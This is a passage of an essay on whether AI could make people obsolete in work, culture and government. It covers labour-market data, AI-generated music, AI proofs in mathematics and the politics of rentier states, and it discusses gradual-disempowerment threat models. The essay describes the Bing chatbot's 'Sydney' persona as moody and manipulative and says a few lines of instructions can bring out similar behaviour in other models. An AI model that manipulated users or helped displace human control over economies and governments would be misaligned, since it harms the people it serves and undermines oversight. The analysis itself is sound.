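The Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) looked for disruption across the entire workforce. As Friedman explains in *AI and Jobs*, it used a government household survey to measure how quickly the mix of occupations was changing. For example, if the number of clerks falls from 20 in every 100 workers to 15 over a few years, five workers in 100 would have to change occupation to restore the old mix, so the measure is 5%.

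By this measure, the mix of jobs has changed slightly faster than it did when computers and the internet spread, but the faster change began before many firms used AI. The Yale researchers don't adjust for interest rates. They rely on the timing, the comparison with earlier technologies, and the fact that they found no sign that people in jobs exposed to AI are doing worse than others. One of them adds in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* that the share of unemployed people who came from exposed jobs had not risen. The lab reached much the same conclusion in a later update, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*.

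Comparing people in jobs exposed to AI with everyone else cancels out anything that hurts both groups equally, but higher interest rates don't hurt everybody equally. If they put builders out of work, they would raise unemployment in the least exposed group, and the comparison would understate any harm from AI.

Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) also reports no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers, though it finds hints that firms have slowed hiring of young people. Anthropic has an interest in the answer, but its result agrees with the others.

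These findings could all be true. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups, so a 19% shortfall amounts to at most about 1% of all jobs. That is easy to miss in a survey of the whole workforce. Unemployment figures can also miss it because statisticians classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had a job doesn't count towards any occupation.

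Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature. That seems right about the cause but a little too dismissive of the finding itself, since the gap in the payroll data has kept growing.

Results also depend on how researchers measure a job's exposure to AI. Fortune (2026) lists five measures that give different answers, some based on how people actually use chatbots and others on what AI could do in principle. Similar measures have misled people before. Anthropic notes that a prominent attempt to identify jobs that could move abroad classed roughly a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable, but that most of those jobs still had healthy growth a decade later.

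### The latest national figures

The employment and pay figures in this table come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), published on 4 December. The figures for productivity and labour's share of income are the bureau's latest.

| Measure | Latest figure | What widespread replacement would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier | A steep rise, until people accepted lower pay |
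| Adults with a job | 59.3%, down from 59.6% a year earlier | A long fall, including among people in mid-career |
| Average hourly pay | $38.10, up 3.0% in a year before inflation | A fall, though possibly after years of growth |
| Output per hour worked | Growing at 3.6% a year | Fast growth for many years |
| Labour share, business sector | 52.8% | A continuing fall towards zero |

The drop in unemployment is less encouraging than it looks. There were 913,000 fewer unemployed people than a year earlier, but also 123,000 fewer people with jobs, and more people were neither working nor looking for work. Retirement probably explains some of this, and the share of adults in the labour force has hardly changed since January.

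Hiring is also weak. Employers added an average of 67,000 jobs a month over the previous year, then lost 6,000 in November. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links this weakness to high interest rates and inflation. Unemployment among graduates aged 25 and over fell from 2.9% to 2.4%, when it should have risen if AI were replacing office workers in large numbers.

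Labour's share of income is the one figure that looks as it would if AI had begun to replace workers. In the United States it was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest level on record (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*), compared with 56–58% in the years before 2018. The series goes back to 1947 (Nordqvist, *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*, 2026). On a different measure, workers' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

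Labour's share of income falls when prices rise faster than labour costs per unit of output. According to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), those costs fell at an annual rate of 0.7% in the third quarter because output per hour grew faster than hourly pay. If prices rose at all that quarter, a larger share of income went to business owners.

That could be an early effect of firms using AI, or of the spending to build it. Both measures of income include the money firms need to replace worn-out equipment, and AI chips lose their value within a few years. A boom in data centres can therefore lower labour's share even if AI replaces no workers. The dispute over how to count research spending applies here too.

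### Why the jobs are still there

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. That period hasn't ended, but there is little sign of this so far. According to Chicago Booth Review, forecasts like his treat a worker as at risk if AI can do one of the worker's tasks, regardless of whether a firm can separate that task from the rest of the job. It quotes *Messy Jobs*, a 2026 book by the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu, which argues that the tasks in most jobs have to be kept together.

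AI could threaten call centre staff more than radiologists, even if it did a larger share of the radiologists' work. A call centre receives thousands of separate questions, so it can send the easy half to AI and employ about half as many people to answer the rest. A radiologist's tasks are harder to separate. She needs to know what is in a scan to explain it to a surgeon, so she may have to look at it even if AI has already read it.

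This may be why beginners have suffered first. Firms often give them self-contained tasks, such as fixing a small bug, and leave senior staff the work that depends on knowing the client or the rest of the software. Brynjolfsson and colleagues similarly suggest that AI replaces knowledge that people can write down and teach, but makes knowledge gained through practice more valuable.

The argument is a better explanation for a delay in job losses than a reason to think jobs are safe. Firms bundled these tasks because people were doing them, and firms could arrange the work differently for machines. AI could also learn to do all the tasks in the bundle.

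### The telephone operators

Machines eventually took over most of the work of telephone operators, once a very common job. In the early twentieth century, an American making a telephone call usually spoke first to an operator, often a young woman, who connected the line by plugging a cord into a switchboard. AT&T began converting its exchanges to mechanical switching in 1919 and converted the last one in 1978. More than half of the American network changed over between 1920 and 1940.

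In *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), the economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied what happened to the operators. Cities changed over in different years, so Feigenbaum and Gross could compare cities that had switched with cities that hadn't. This separated the effect of the machines from that of the Depression, which hit the whole country. After a changeover, the number of young women working as operators in a city quickly fell by half to four-fifths.

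Feigenbaum and Gross also traced individual women through the census. Ten years after the machines arrived, those who had been operators at the time were more likely than similar women to be in lower-paid work or to have no job. But women who reached working age after the changeover were about as likely to have a job as earlier women had been, because growing demand for secretaries and restaurant staff made up for the lost switchboard jobs.

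So far, AI seems to have hurt newcomers and spared people who already have jobs, the opposite of what mechanical switching did to telephone operators. One possible reason is that a mechanical switch did all of an operator's ordinary work, so her experience was suddenly worth little. Current AI still leaves plenty for an experienced programmer to do. If AI learned to do the rest, experienced workers could be hurt as the operators were.

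The later women were fine because an automatic switch could not type a letter or serve lunch. AI can already type the letter.

### What economists expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of economists, AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The typical respondent expected AI to improve a great deal by 2030 without changing the economy very much. They expected growth of 2.5% a year, somewhat above the usual forecasts of about 2%. They also expected labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, to fall slightly as the population aged.

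The survey also asked respondents to suppose that AI progressed rapidly and became better than people at many mental and physical tasks. In that case, experts expected economic growth of about 4% a year and a fall in labour force participation from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed about half of that fall, or around 10 million lost jobs, to AI. The typical expert therefore still expected most adults to be in the labour force, far from a future in which machines replace nearly all work. Forecasts varied widely, however, and HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* reports that the economists' 10th-percentile forecast for participation was below 45%.

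Experts disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how capable it would become, so another year of impressive test results might not bring them much closer to agreement. Economists gave exceptionally rapid AI progress a 14% chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. They might give a higher figure now, because the survey closed before AI solved the ARC-AGI-3 games and proved the cycle double cover conjecture.

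Amateur and professional forecasters on the website Metaculus are gloomier about the near future. Their median forecast in the site's *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* is that American employment will be 1% higher in 2027, 0.5% lower in 2030 and 4% lower in 2035. A 4% fall would mean about 6.5 million fewer jobs.

Some of these numbers are less like predictions than they appear. Bharat Chandar, one of the three researchers behind the payroll study, answered the survey and describes his reasoning in *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*. He assumed that everything except AI would continue as it is now, which he says has no chance of happening, and worked out what a simple model implied. Someone who agreed with him about AI but allowed for wars, new laws and surprises could give a very different number. Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren't Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market*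 (2026) found experts uncertain about how and where AI would affect jobs.

Many economists want action despite the uncertainty. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement that institutions "must act now". Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, whose director Erik Brynjolfsson led the payroll study, organised it. ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) notes that the statement is only four sentences long. The signatories warn that AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They ask leaders to build incentives, safeguards and institutions that steer AI towards complementing people.

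That is close to what Acemoglu wants, but the statement doesn't propose a particular tax, benefit or law. This probably helped it attract so many signatures, because both people who expect mass unemployment and people who merely think it possible could sign it.

### Which figures to watch

Today's employment and pay figures are compatible with all five positions. Even someone certain that machines will eventually replace nearly everyone could expect 4% unemployment in 2026. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise for a long time before they collapse, and Jones and Tonetti found that the two very different futures they considered look the same for about 75 years.

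The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a dashboard that tracks the gap between young workers in exposed jobs and other young workers each month. But a wider gap among people in their late twenties would be hard to interpret, because firms that hired few 23-year-olds in 2024 will be short of experienced 28-year-olds in 2029 even if AI has stopped improving. A rise in the number of experienced people losing exposed jobs would be much stronger evidence that AI had begun to replace them.

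Pay in jobs that AI can't yet do may be even more informative. If firms stopped hiring junior accountants while the pay of electricians and carers rose, that would suggest the remaining human work was becoming more valuable. If their pay instead fell because former office workers were crowding into those jobs, that would look more like the start of the collapse that Korinek and Suh describe.

Labour's share of income is more informative alongside pay. If the share keeps falling while pay rises, workers are getting richer more slowly than owners, as Restrepo expects in the long run. If both fall for several years, workers are becoming poorer. A few months of data are not enough to support either conclusion, because recent figures can change substantially. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers added 60,000 jobs in September 2026, then revised the figure to 3,000.

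## Whether culture would still need human makers and audiences

Employment figures can't show whether culture still needs people, because most people who sing, tell jokes or pass on recipes aren't paid for it. "Obsolete" here could mean that culture no longer needs people to make it, to enjoy it, or to judge what is good. Machines could take over any one of these roles and leave the other two to people.

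### Ideas that need hosts

Kulveit and colleagues count beliefs, values and habits as culture, along with art, and they treat culture as something that evolves. The ideas people copy most become common. A good recipe spreads because it helps whoever has it, while a chain letter spreads by exploiting people's fears. Both need people to spread them. An idea that ruins the people who hold it soon has few left to pass it on, and societies with very harmful practices tend to be outcompeted by their neighbours.

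The Shakers, a Christian sect, forbade sex even within marriage. They had several thousand members in nineteenth-century America and have only a handful now, though their furniture designs have lasted much better.

Suppose each believer in some idea wins over one new person every two years. If believers stay active for ten years, each recruits five others and the idea spreads. If the idea is so harmful that believers last only a year, each recruits half a person on average and the idea dies out. Now suppose chatbots also promote the idea and win over one more person for every believer. Each believer then leads to 1.5 new ones on average, so the idea keeps spreading however much it harms them.

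Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could remove the old limit on harmful ideas, because it could both produce ideas and choose which to pass on. The printing press changed how ideas travelled, but somebody still had to write the pamphlet and somebody else had to think it worth sharing. Brinkmann and colleagues had made part of this argument in "Machine Culture" (2023). As *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) recounts, they argued that machines were already changing how new ideas arise, how people pass them on and which ones survive. For example, chatbots teach people things, and recommendation software affects whom people learn from.

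The standard example of a machine's new idea is Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in a game of Go in 2016. AlphaGo, which had found the move by playing against itself, estimated that a human would have played it one time in 10,000. But such discoveries don't automatically become part of human culture. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) finds that people can preserve machines' strategies only if they can learn them, teach them and see that they work. If so, people still select which machine discoveries their culture keeps.

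Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody, manipulative character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of instructions can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies, and developers usually have to adjust their models to prevent it. Sydney lasted partly because AI models can easily reproduce the character, but it was people who posted the conversations, presumably because they found Sydney funny or alarming.

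### How much protection was there?

The failure of badly run societies was never a very strong limit on harmful ideas. Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for centuries without Chinese society collapsing, and the practice ended largely because people campaigned against it. Deliberate criticism may have protected people more. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the limit was imperfect, and they count criticism and education as a separate safeguard. But they worry that this safeguard may be too slow, because people took decades to become wary of spam and online radicalisation, and AI could produce and test new forms of manipulation much faster.

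Someone also has to pay for the electricity the machines use. If human customers pay for the machines, an idea that circulates only among machines still depends on people. It could do without them only if the machines earned enough from other machines to cover their costs. The claim that culture could do without people therefore depends on the claim that the economy could too.

Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans argued in 2025 that large AI models are better understood as a cultural technology, like print or bureaucracy, than as independent agents, because they summarise and rearrange what people have already made. *Technohybridism* (2026) similarly treats machine-written text as one more source of new linguistic usage, from which people and institutions still select. These views seem right about a chatbot that answers a question and stops, but they fit less well once AI agents deal mostly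 with each other. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) argues that a population of such agents can have its own cultural evolution, because the agents behave differently from one another and successful behaviour can spread among them.

### Ninety thousand songs a day

Measured only by the number of songs, machines have already replaced many human makers of music. The streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). In early 2025 it received 10,000 a day. If each track lasts three minutes, about 560 people would each have to listen for eight hours to get through one day's AI uploads.

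Few people listen to AI-generated tracks on Deezer. The tracks make up only 1–3% of streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent. Fraudsters upload songs and use software to play them repeatedly so they can collect royalties, which means that neither the musician nor the audience is human. If AI tracks get 2% of streams and 85% of those are fake, genuine listening to AI music makes up 0.3% of all streams.

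AI music's 1–3% share of listening on Deezer is better evidence about the company's rules than about listeners' taste. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) attributes the low share to the company's policy of keeping AI tracks out of recommendations and editors' playlists. Other services are less restrictive. The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026) reports that AI bands get millions of streams on Spotify without telling listeners how they made the music. In Music Week's *Deezer launches online AI music detector covering 20 streaming platforms*, Deezer's chief executive says that nearly half of the users who join from another service have AI tracks in their playlists. However, a single AI track among hundreds would be enough for a user to be counted, and Deezer sells detection software, so it benefits if the rest of the industry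 is worried.

A listener can't judge 90,000 new songs a day, so software has to narrow them down first. At Deezer, people decided what the software should leave out. A service run only to keep users listening could leave out different songs, and most of its users might never notice.

### Can people tell, and do they mind?

In October 2025 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adults in eight countries for Deezer. They heard two AI songs and one made by people, and 97% couldn't tell which were which. If they had to label all three songs correctly, one in eight would have succeeded by guessing, so a 3% success rate suggests that these particular songs were misleading. Other songs might have been easier.

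Porter and Machery (2024) found a similar result for poetry. People shown poems by famous poets and imitations by ChatGPT correctly identified which were which slightly less than half the time, and they rated the AI poems more highly. Most participants did not read poetry regularly, and Porter and Machery suspect they liked the AI poems because they were easier to understand. Keen readers might have judged differently, but enthusiasts are a small part of the audience for most kinds of art.

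People often want to know who made something even when they can't hear the difference. In the Ipsos survey, 80% wanted labels on fully AI-generated music and 45% of streaming users wanted to be able to filter it out. Deezer's software can label this music because AI tools leave traces in the sound that people usually can't hear. The company says the software misses about two AI tracks in 1,000 and wrongly flags fewer than one human track in 10,000.

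Reliable labels would let human musicians market their work as human-made. But labels might not be enough, since buyers of computer games in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment offered more for the AI-designed games even when they knew which ones those were. Deezer's label also covers only music that is entirely AI-generated. It would not apply to a song if the songwriter let AI write the chorus and then sang it herself, and it probably won't apply to a lot of future music.

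### More good stories, more alike

AI can improve individual works while making them more alike. Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write very short stories, some with ideas from AI. Readers thought the stories with AI ideas were more creative and better written, especially when the writer was not very creative. But those stories were also more similar to each other. In Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), Indian and American participants wrote about their own cultures with AI suggestions, and the Indian participants' writing became more like the Americans'.

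Individual writers have little reason to resist this, because their own stories improve. But readers get less variety, and later writers have fewer unusual ideas to build on.

AlphaGo's Move 37 shows that AI can also increase variety. AlphaGo could learn to play strange moves because the rules of Go determine who has won. Language models learn first from what people have written and then from which answers people like, which favors common and agreeable ideas. AI may therefore add variety in fields with a clear test of success and reduce it where success is a matter of taste. Developers could probably make models produce less conventional work, but customers would have to want it.

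### What mathematicians are for

Mathematics has the clearest test of success of any human practice, and AI can now pass it on some of the hardest problems. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that Alpöge posted a four-page note and a computer-checkable proof of 17 million lines. Reading that proof at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take more than a year and a half. A computer can confirm that it is correct without anyone learning why the hypothesis is true.

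Two months earlier, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, had objected to this way of working. In their declaration, which Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accept that AI can solve major problems but call solving problems only a "tool and proxy" for understanding. When a person solved a famous problem, they had usually found a new idea. Other mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying the solution until it was fit for a textbook. The medallists fear that AI companies will produce answers so quickly that nobody will discuss and simplify them. They also say that students need problems to learn on.

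More than 7,200 people had signed within five days. *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) presents two critics. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, points out that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully understood, including one whose proof runs to thousands of pages by many people. Nguyen thinks a machine's proof is no different, and that understanding is partly a luxury. The other critic, M. Levent Doğan, agrees with the medallists about understanding but finds their complaint a little hypocritical, because universities have spent decades hiring and promoting people for the number of papers they publish.

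Nguyen is right that no mathematician understands everything, but a mathematician who relies on another's theorem can usually ask somebody about it. If machines produced a growing share of theorems and nobody studied them, there might be nobody to ask. Doğan's complaint is fair, but it is more a reason to change how universities reward people than to welcome so many new results.

If the goal is for people to understand mathematics, AI can't make mathematicians obsolete, because it can't do the understanding for them. But the people who pay for mathematics may have a different goal. An engineer, for example, may only need to know that a result is true. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász acknowledges that pure mathematicians have often found it hard to justify their work to funders. He wants to preserve people's ability to understand and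 explore the subject, without keeping problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working. AI could also learn to explain its proofs very well, in which case people might be needed only as students, and few universities pay people to study.

Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, are more hopeful. They expect mathematicians to interpret what machines discover, repair the existing literature and decide what is worth knowing. Some of this has begun on a public site, described by Torres (2026) in *No. 031*, where mathematicians add missing citations and clarify proofs in papers that OpenAI released in October. This work is useful, but AI may soon be able to do it, and it is very different from what most of them went into mathematics to do.

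### Who gets the credit

AI use in mathematics has spread faster than the rules for it. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* reports that the share of new papers mentioning AI help rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. Six percent of papers credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Some of the rise may come from mathematicians becoming more open about using AI.

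The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, holds that only people should get credit or bear responsibility for a result. It argues that AI models draw on a vast amount of published human work, often without citing it, so naming the machine as author would hide the people whose work it used. Some mathematicians refused to sign because they think an AI system that finds a valid proof should sometimes count as its author. Michael Harris, who helped write the declaration, replies in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* that the rule is a political position and doesn't follow from any abstract definition of an author.

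That is a more honest defence than claiming that machines can't discover anything. Authorship has always combined credit for finding a result with responsibility for errors, and AI separates the two. A person can vouch for a proof that Claude found, but Claude can't lose its reputation over a mistake in it. Under the Leiden rule, somebody is still responsible, but a person's list of papers no longer shows what they can do. Etingof and Gerovitch would therefore have universities rely more on talks, discussion and oral examinations when hiring.

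A dispute at Caltech shows that mathematicians can still decide what their subject rewards. Students there planned a "Mathathon" in which 100 teams would use AI to attack open problems for 40 hours, and Anthropic agreed to give them $1 million in computing credits. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, about 2,000 mathematicians signed a letter against it and about 2,000 people applied to take part. After the two sides talked, the organisers changed the task to finding new proofs of old results, such as one whose proof takes up more than 250 pages of a 1963 journal. A computer can check whether a new proof is correct, but people have to judge whether it is clearer. Anthropic and the other AI company involved had left by the time the task changed, and a trading firm and a nonprofit led by Terence Tao replaced them.

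### Chess and concerts

People who doubt that machines will push humans out of culture usually bring up chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a program on a phone can now beat any human player. Chess became more popular anyway, and the website Chess.com passed 100 million members in 2022. Far fewer people watch the tournaments that programs play against each other, although the standard of play is far higher.

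People still play and watch chess, but they now largely rely on programs to judge positions. Commentators used to argue over who was winning. Now a bar at the side of the screen shows a program's evaluation, and a viewer who barely knows the rules can see that a grandmaster has blundered. Top players prepare their openings with the same programs. Few of them seem to regret it, since the programs judge positions better than people do and a person still has to win the game.

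Music may not follow the same path as chess, because people can enjoy a song without knowing who made it. A chess game is a contest, so it matters who made the moves, and organisers ban players who secretly consult a program. As with podcasts, loyalty to human players also supports few jobs, and hardly any of the millions of chess players earn a living from tournaments.

Concerts are closer to chess. People have been able to hear recordings at home for more than a century, yet Taylor Swift sold over $2 billion of tickets on one tour in 2023 and 2024. The audience was paying for her presence and each other's company, which a better recording would not have replaced. But since 2022, audiences in London have filled an arena to watch digital versions of ABBA. The show is a weak example of machine-made culture, because it has a live band and the digital figures depict real people, but it does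 suggest that an audience can enjoy being together without the performers it came to see.

### What marginal human culture would look like

Human culture could flourish and still be marginal. Kulveit and colleagues compare this possible future to the present situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and can reach more people than before, but whose cultures have little influence in the countries around them. Record numbers of chess players or concert ticket sales would therefore be weak evidence that human culture was safe.

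Listening habits would be more informative on a service that recommended AI and human music on equal terms and removed fake streams. Even there, a 90% share for AI wouldn't prove that people had lost control, because they might like it. It would matter more whether they could go back to human music if they changed their minds. Before the end of 2026, Deezer plans to let users exclude AI music from searches. If people use such switches and human musicians gain listeners as a result, listeners still have control. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a time when refusing AI would mean missing most jokes, news and conversation, much as refusing a lawyer makes it hard to deal with a court.

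It would also be a bad sign if human artists began working mainly for machines. Musicians and writers already adapt their work to suit recommendation software, but they do it to reach people. The equivalent in mathematics would be researchers choosing questions because AI can answer them, which the Leiden Declaration lists as a threat. One could check for this by asking mathematicians how they chose their problems and by counting how many important new theorems at least one living person can explain.

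The most alarming evidence would be a harmful belief that machines kept spreading even as its human believers died or gave it up. Sydney is the closest example so far, though it did very little harm.

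## Whether governments would still answer to citizens they do not need

People who lost their influence over the economy or culture could try to regain it through the state, but only if the state still answered to them. "Obsolete" here means having no real say in what the government does.

### Why rulers bargained

The sociologist Charles Tilly, in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), traced many of the rights of European citizens to war. A king who wanted to fight needed soldiers, money and supplies, and his subjects had them. He could take some by force, but people hid their grain, ran away or rebelled, so it was often easier to offer them something in return. Parliaments gained much of their power over taxes this way. Once governments began to conscript ordinary men, they had to bargain with them too. Britain gave nearly all men the vote in 1918, at the end of a war for which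 it had conscripted millions of them.

Tilly also noted that many new states in the twentieth century could get weapons and money without bargaining with their citizens, because a superpower supplied them or they sold commodities. He thought this helped to explain why their armies were so powerful and their citizens had so little control over them. AI could let any government do the same, because it could supply the tax revenue, the labour and eventually the soldiers.

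Suppose a government raises 100 a year, of which 60 comes from taxes on wages. If everybody stops work for a month, it loses 5% of its annual revenue. If AI companies then start paying it another 900 a year, the same strike costs it 0.5%.

Being needed does not give people rights unless they can also refuse to cooperate. American planters depended completely on the people they enslaved, and the Soviet Union needed its workers and soldiers as much as any democracy did. People can also gain rights without being needed for war, as women in New Zealand did when they won the vote in 1893. Governments' dependence on their citizens seems to be one of several causes of political rights, so if that dependence ended, those rights would probably weaken but not necessarily disappear.

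### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine apply this reasoning to AI in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people make them money and can threaten their hold on power. Schools, roads and fair courts pay for themselves because educated workers with secure property produce more and pay more tax. If AI produced the wealth, that return would disappear. Parents might still want human teachers, as Imas expects, but the government would have less reason to pay for them.

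The name "intelligence curse" comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries with a lot of oil or minerals to treat their people worse than other countries do. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and its army, and its rulers know that the oil will run out, which gives them a reason to develop other industries. Neither would be true of AI. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Taxes on companies made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

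Governments already spend huge sums on people who will never repay them, such as dementia patients. The fact that a government no longer needs its citizens is therefore a weaker reason to expect neglect than it seems. The argument that governments would neglect citizens depends mostly on whether people could still threaten a government that did so.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with Kulveit, thinks governments could not keep answering to citizens they do not need. He told Rob Wiblin in a 2025 interview that Western states have treated their people well for the last two or three centuries because the states needed them. Countries that educated and freed their citizens grew richer and fought better, so their rivals had to copy them. Once AI does the work and the fighting, he expects competition to favour countries that keep their citizens under control.

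He gives two reasons why a government might take away freedoms it now tolerates. Most people today can't block roads all day because they have jobs. If 30% or 40% of people had nothing else to do, he thinks the state would have to restrict protest or collapse. Governments also have to let people move around freely now so that they can get to work, and they would lose that reason if people no longer worked. He also expects people to care less about each other's rights. If everyone lives on benefits from a fixed budget, a group that argues well for itself takes money from everybody else. He concedes that this argument fails if people can persuade the government to enlarge the budget.

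Duvenaud seems too quick to assume that a government would choose repression. If AI had made the economy a hundred times larger, paying the protesters would be very cheap. He estimates a 70–80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100, though that covers much more than democracy. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, also considers a future in which AGI breaks democratic institutions, but calls it a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome.

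### What oil did to governments

The closest test of this question is the rentier state, which is funded by income such as oil revenue and depends little on taxing its citizens. Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani set out the theory in *The Rentier State* (1987). The money comes from abroad and only a few people produce it, so the government's main job is to distribute it. Citizens who pay little tax have less reason to demand a say in government, and the government can buy their support with subsidies and easy jobs.

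In 2001, Michael Ross analyzed data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that relied on oil exports were less democratic than others, both in the Middle East and elsewhere, even after he adjusted for income. He found some support for the idea that low taxes and generous spending weaken demands for democracy. He also found that oil money pays for larger security forces.

But oil states may have been undemocratic for other reasons. Several Gulf monarchies, for example, predate their oil industries. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed countries over time, with some data going back to 1800, to see whether each became less democratic as it relied more on oil or minerals. In 2011 they reported that countries generally did not, and some of their results linked greater reliance to more democracy.

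Jørgen Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data in 2014 and found that oil did hold back democracy after about 1980. By then many governments had nationalised their oil and were collecting profits that had previously gone to foreign companies. The timing fits the theory, which is about what governments do with the money, but the evidence would be more convincing if the pattern held throughout the data.

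Even if oil does harm democracy, it doesn't always make rulers neglect people. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and the same family had ruled each country since at least the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made the comparison, think rulers share the money when they fear a revolt, and Oman's sultan had faced a long rebellion in the south of the country. Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and drones could remove that fear by making revolt hopeless.

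Qatar may be the closest existing case to a country that doesn't need its citizens' work. Citizens are about an eighth of the population, and migrants do most of the labour. The citizens are rich but have little political power. They elected most members of an advisory council for the first time in 2021, and a 2024 referendum approved ending those elections. This looks a lot like relative disempowerment. But the migrants, whose work the country does need, have fewer rights than the citizens, which is the opposite of what the simplest version of the dependence theory predicts.

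### Norway and the pensioners

Norway is the usual counterexample. It had been a stable democracy for decades before it found oil, with honest officials and a critical press, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti suggesting that this order matters, because most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic mostly did not.

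Norway shows that good institutions can survive a large income from oil, which is encouraging for countries that are democracies when AGI arrives. But Norway still gets most of its revenue from other sources, and still needs its citizens to teach, nurse and serve in the army. Nobody has tested whether good institutions can survive when the government doesn't need people for anything.

British pensioners are evidence that votes can protect people who don't work. Since 2011 the government has generally raised the state pension every year by whichever is highest of wage growth, inflation or 2.5%. Between 2016 and 2020 it froze most benefits for people of working age. Pensioners were no more useful to the economy than the unemployed, but they vote in large numbers and the public sympathises with them.

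If most people lost their jobs, they would still be a majority, and they might sympathise with each other more than workers now sympathise with the unemployed. The comparison with pensioners is weaker in another way, because pensioners live in a state that still needs people to collect taxes and enforce the law, and AI could take over those jobs too.

### Officials, laws, courts and police

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state's need for human staff limits what it can do to its citizens, because staff can object, delay or refuse.

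Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used simple arithmetic and no AI, shows what can go wrong when software replaces officials. From 2015 the government used software to look for people who had claimed too much in benefits. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. The software spread her earnings over all 26 fortnights of the year, calculated that she had earned A$1,000 a fortnight while claiming, and sent her a demand for repayment. Staff had previously checked such cases by hand. The government wrongly pursued more than 400,000 people before it gave up the method in 2019, when welfare recipients challenged it in court.

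Courts have relied on human discretion too. In eighteenth-century England, stealing goods worth 40 shillings or more from a house carried the death penalty. Juries that thought this too harsh often valued the goods at 39 shillings, even when they were worth more. An AI judge would be quick and cheap, which would help people who can't afford a long case, and its makers could design it to be merciful. But the government would then decide how much mercy to allow, whereas those juries could be more lenient than the law.

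AI could also draft laws. A minister who wanted to change the tax system could have 500 consistent amendments by the evening, where a team of lawyers might need months. Opposition parties could use AI to find out what the amendments did, which might help small parties that can't afford many advisers. The danger is that nobody in parliament would understand the law well enough to object to it. Duvenaud expects politicians to become "passthroughs" for AI advice, and thinks voters would at first feel better represented as a result.

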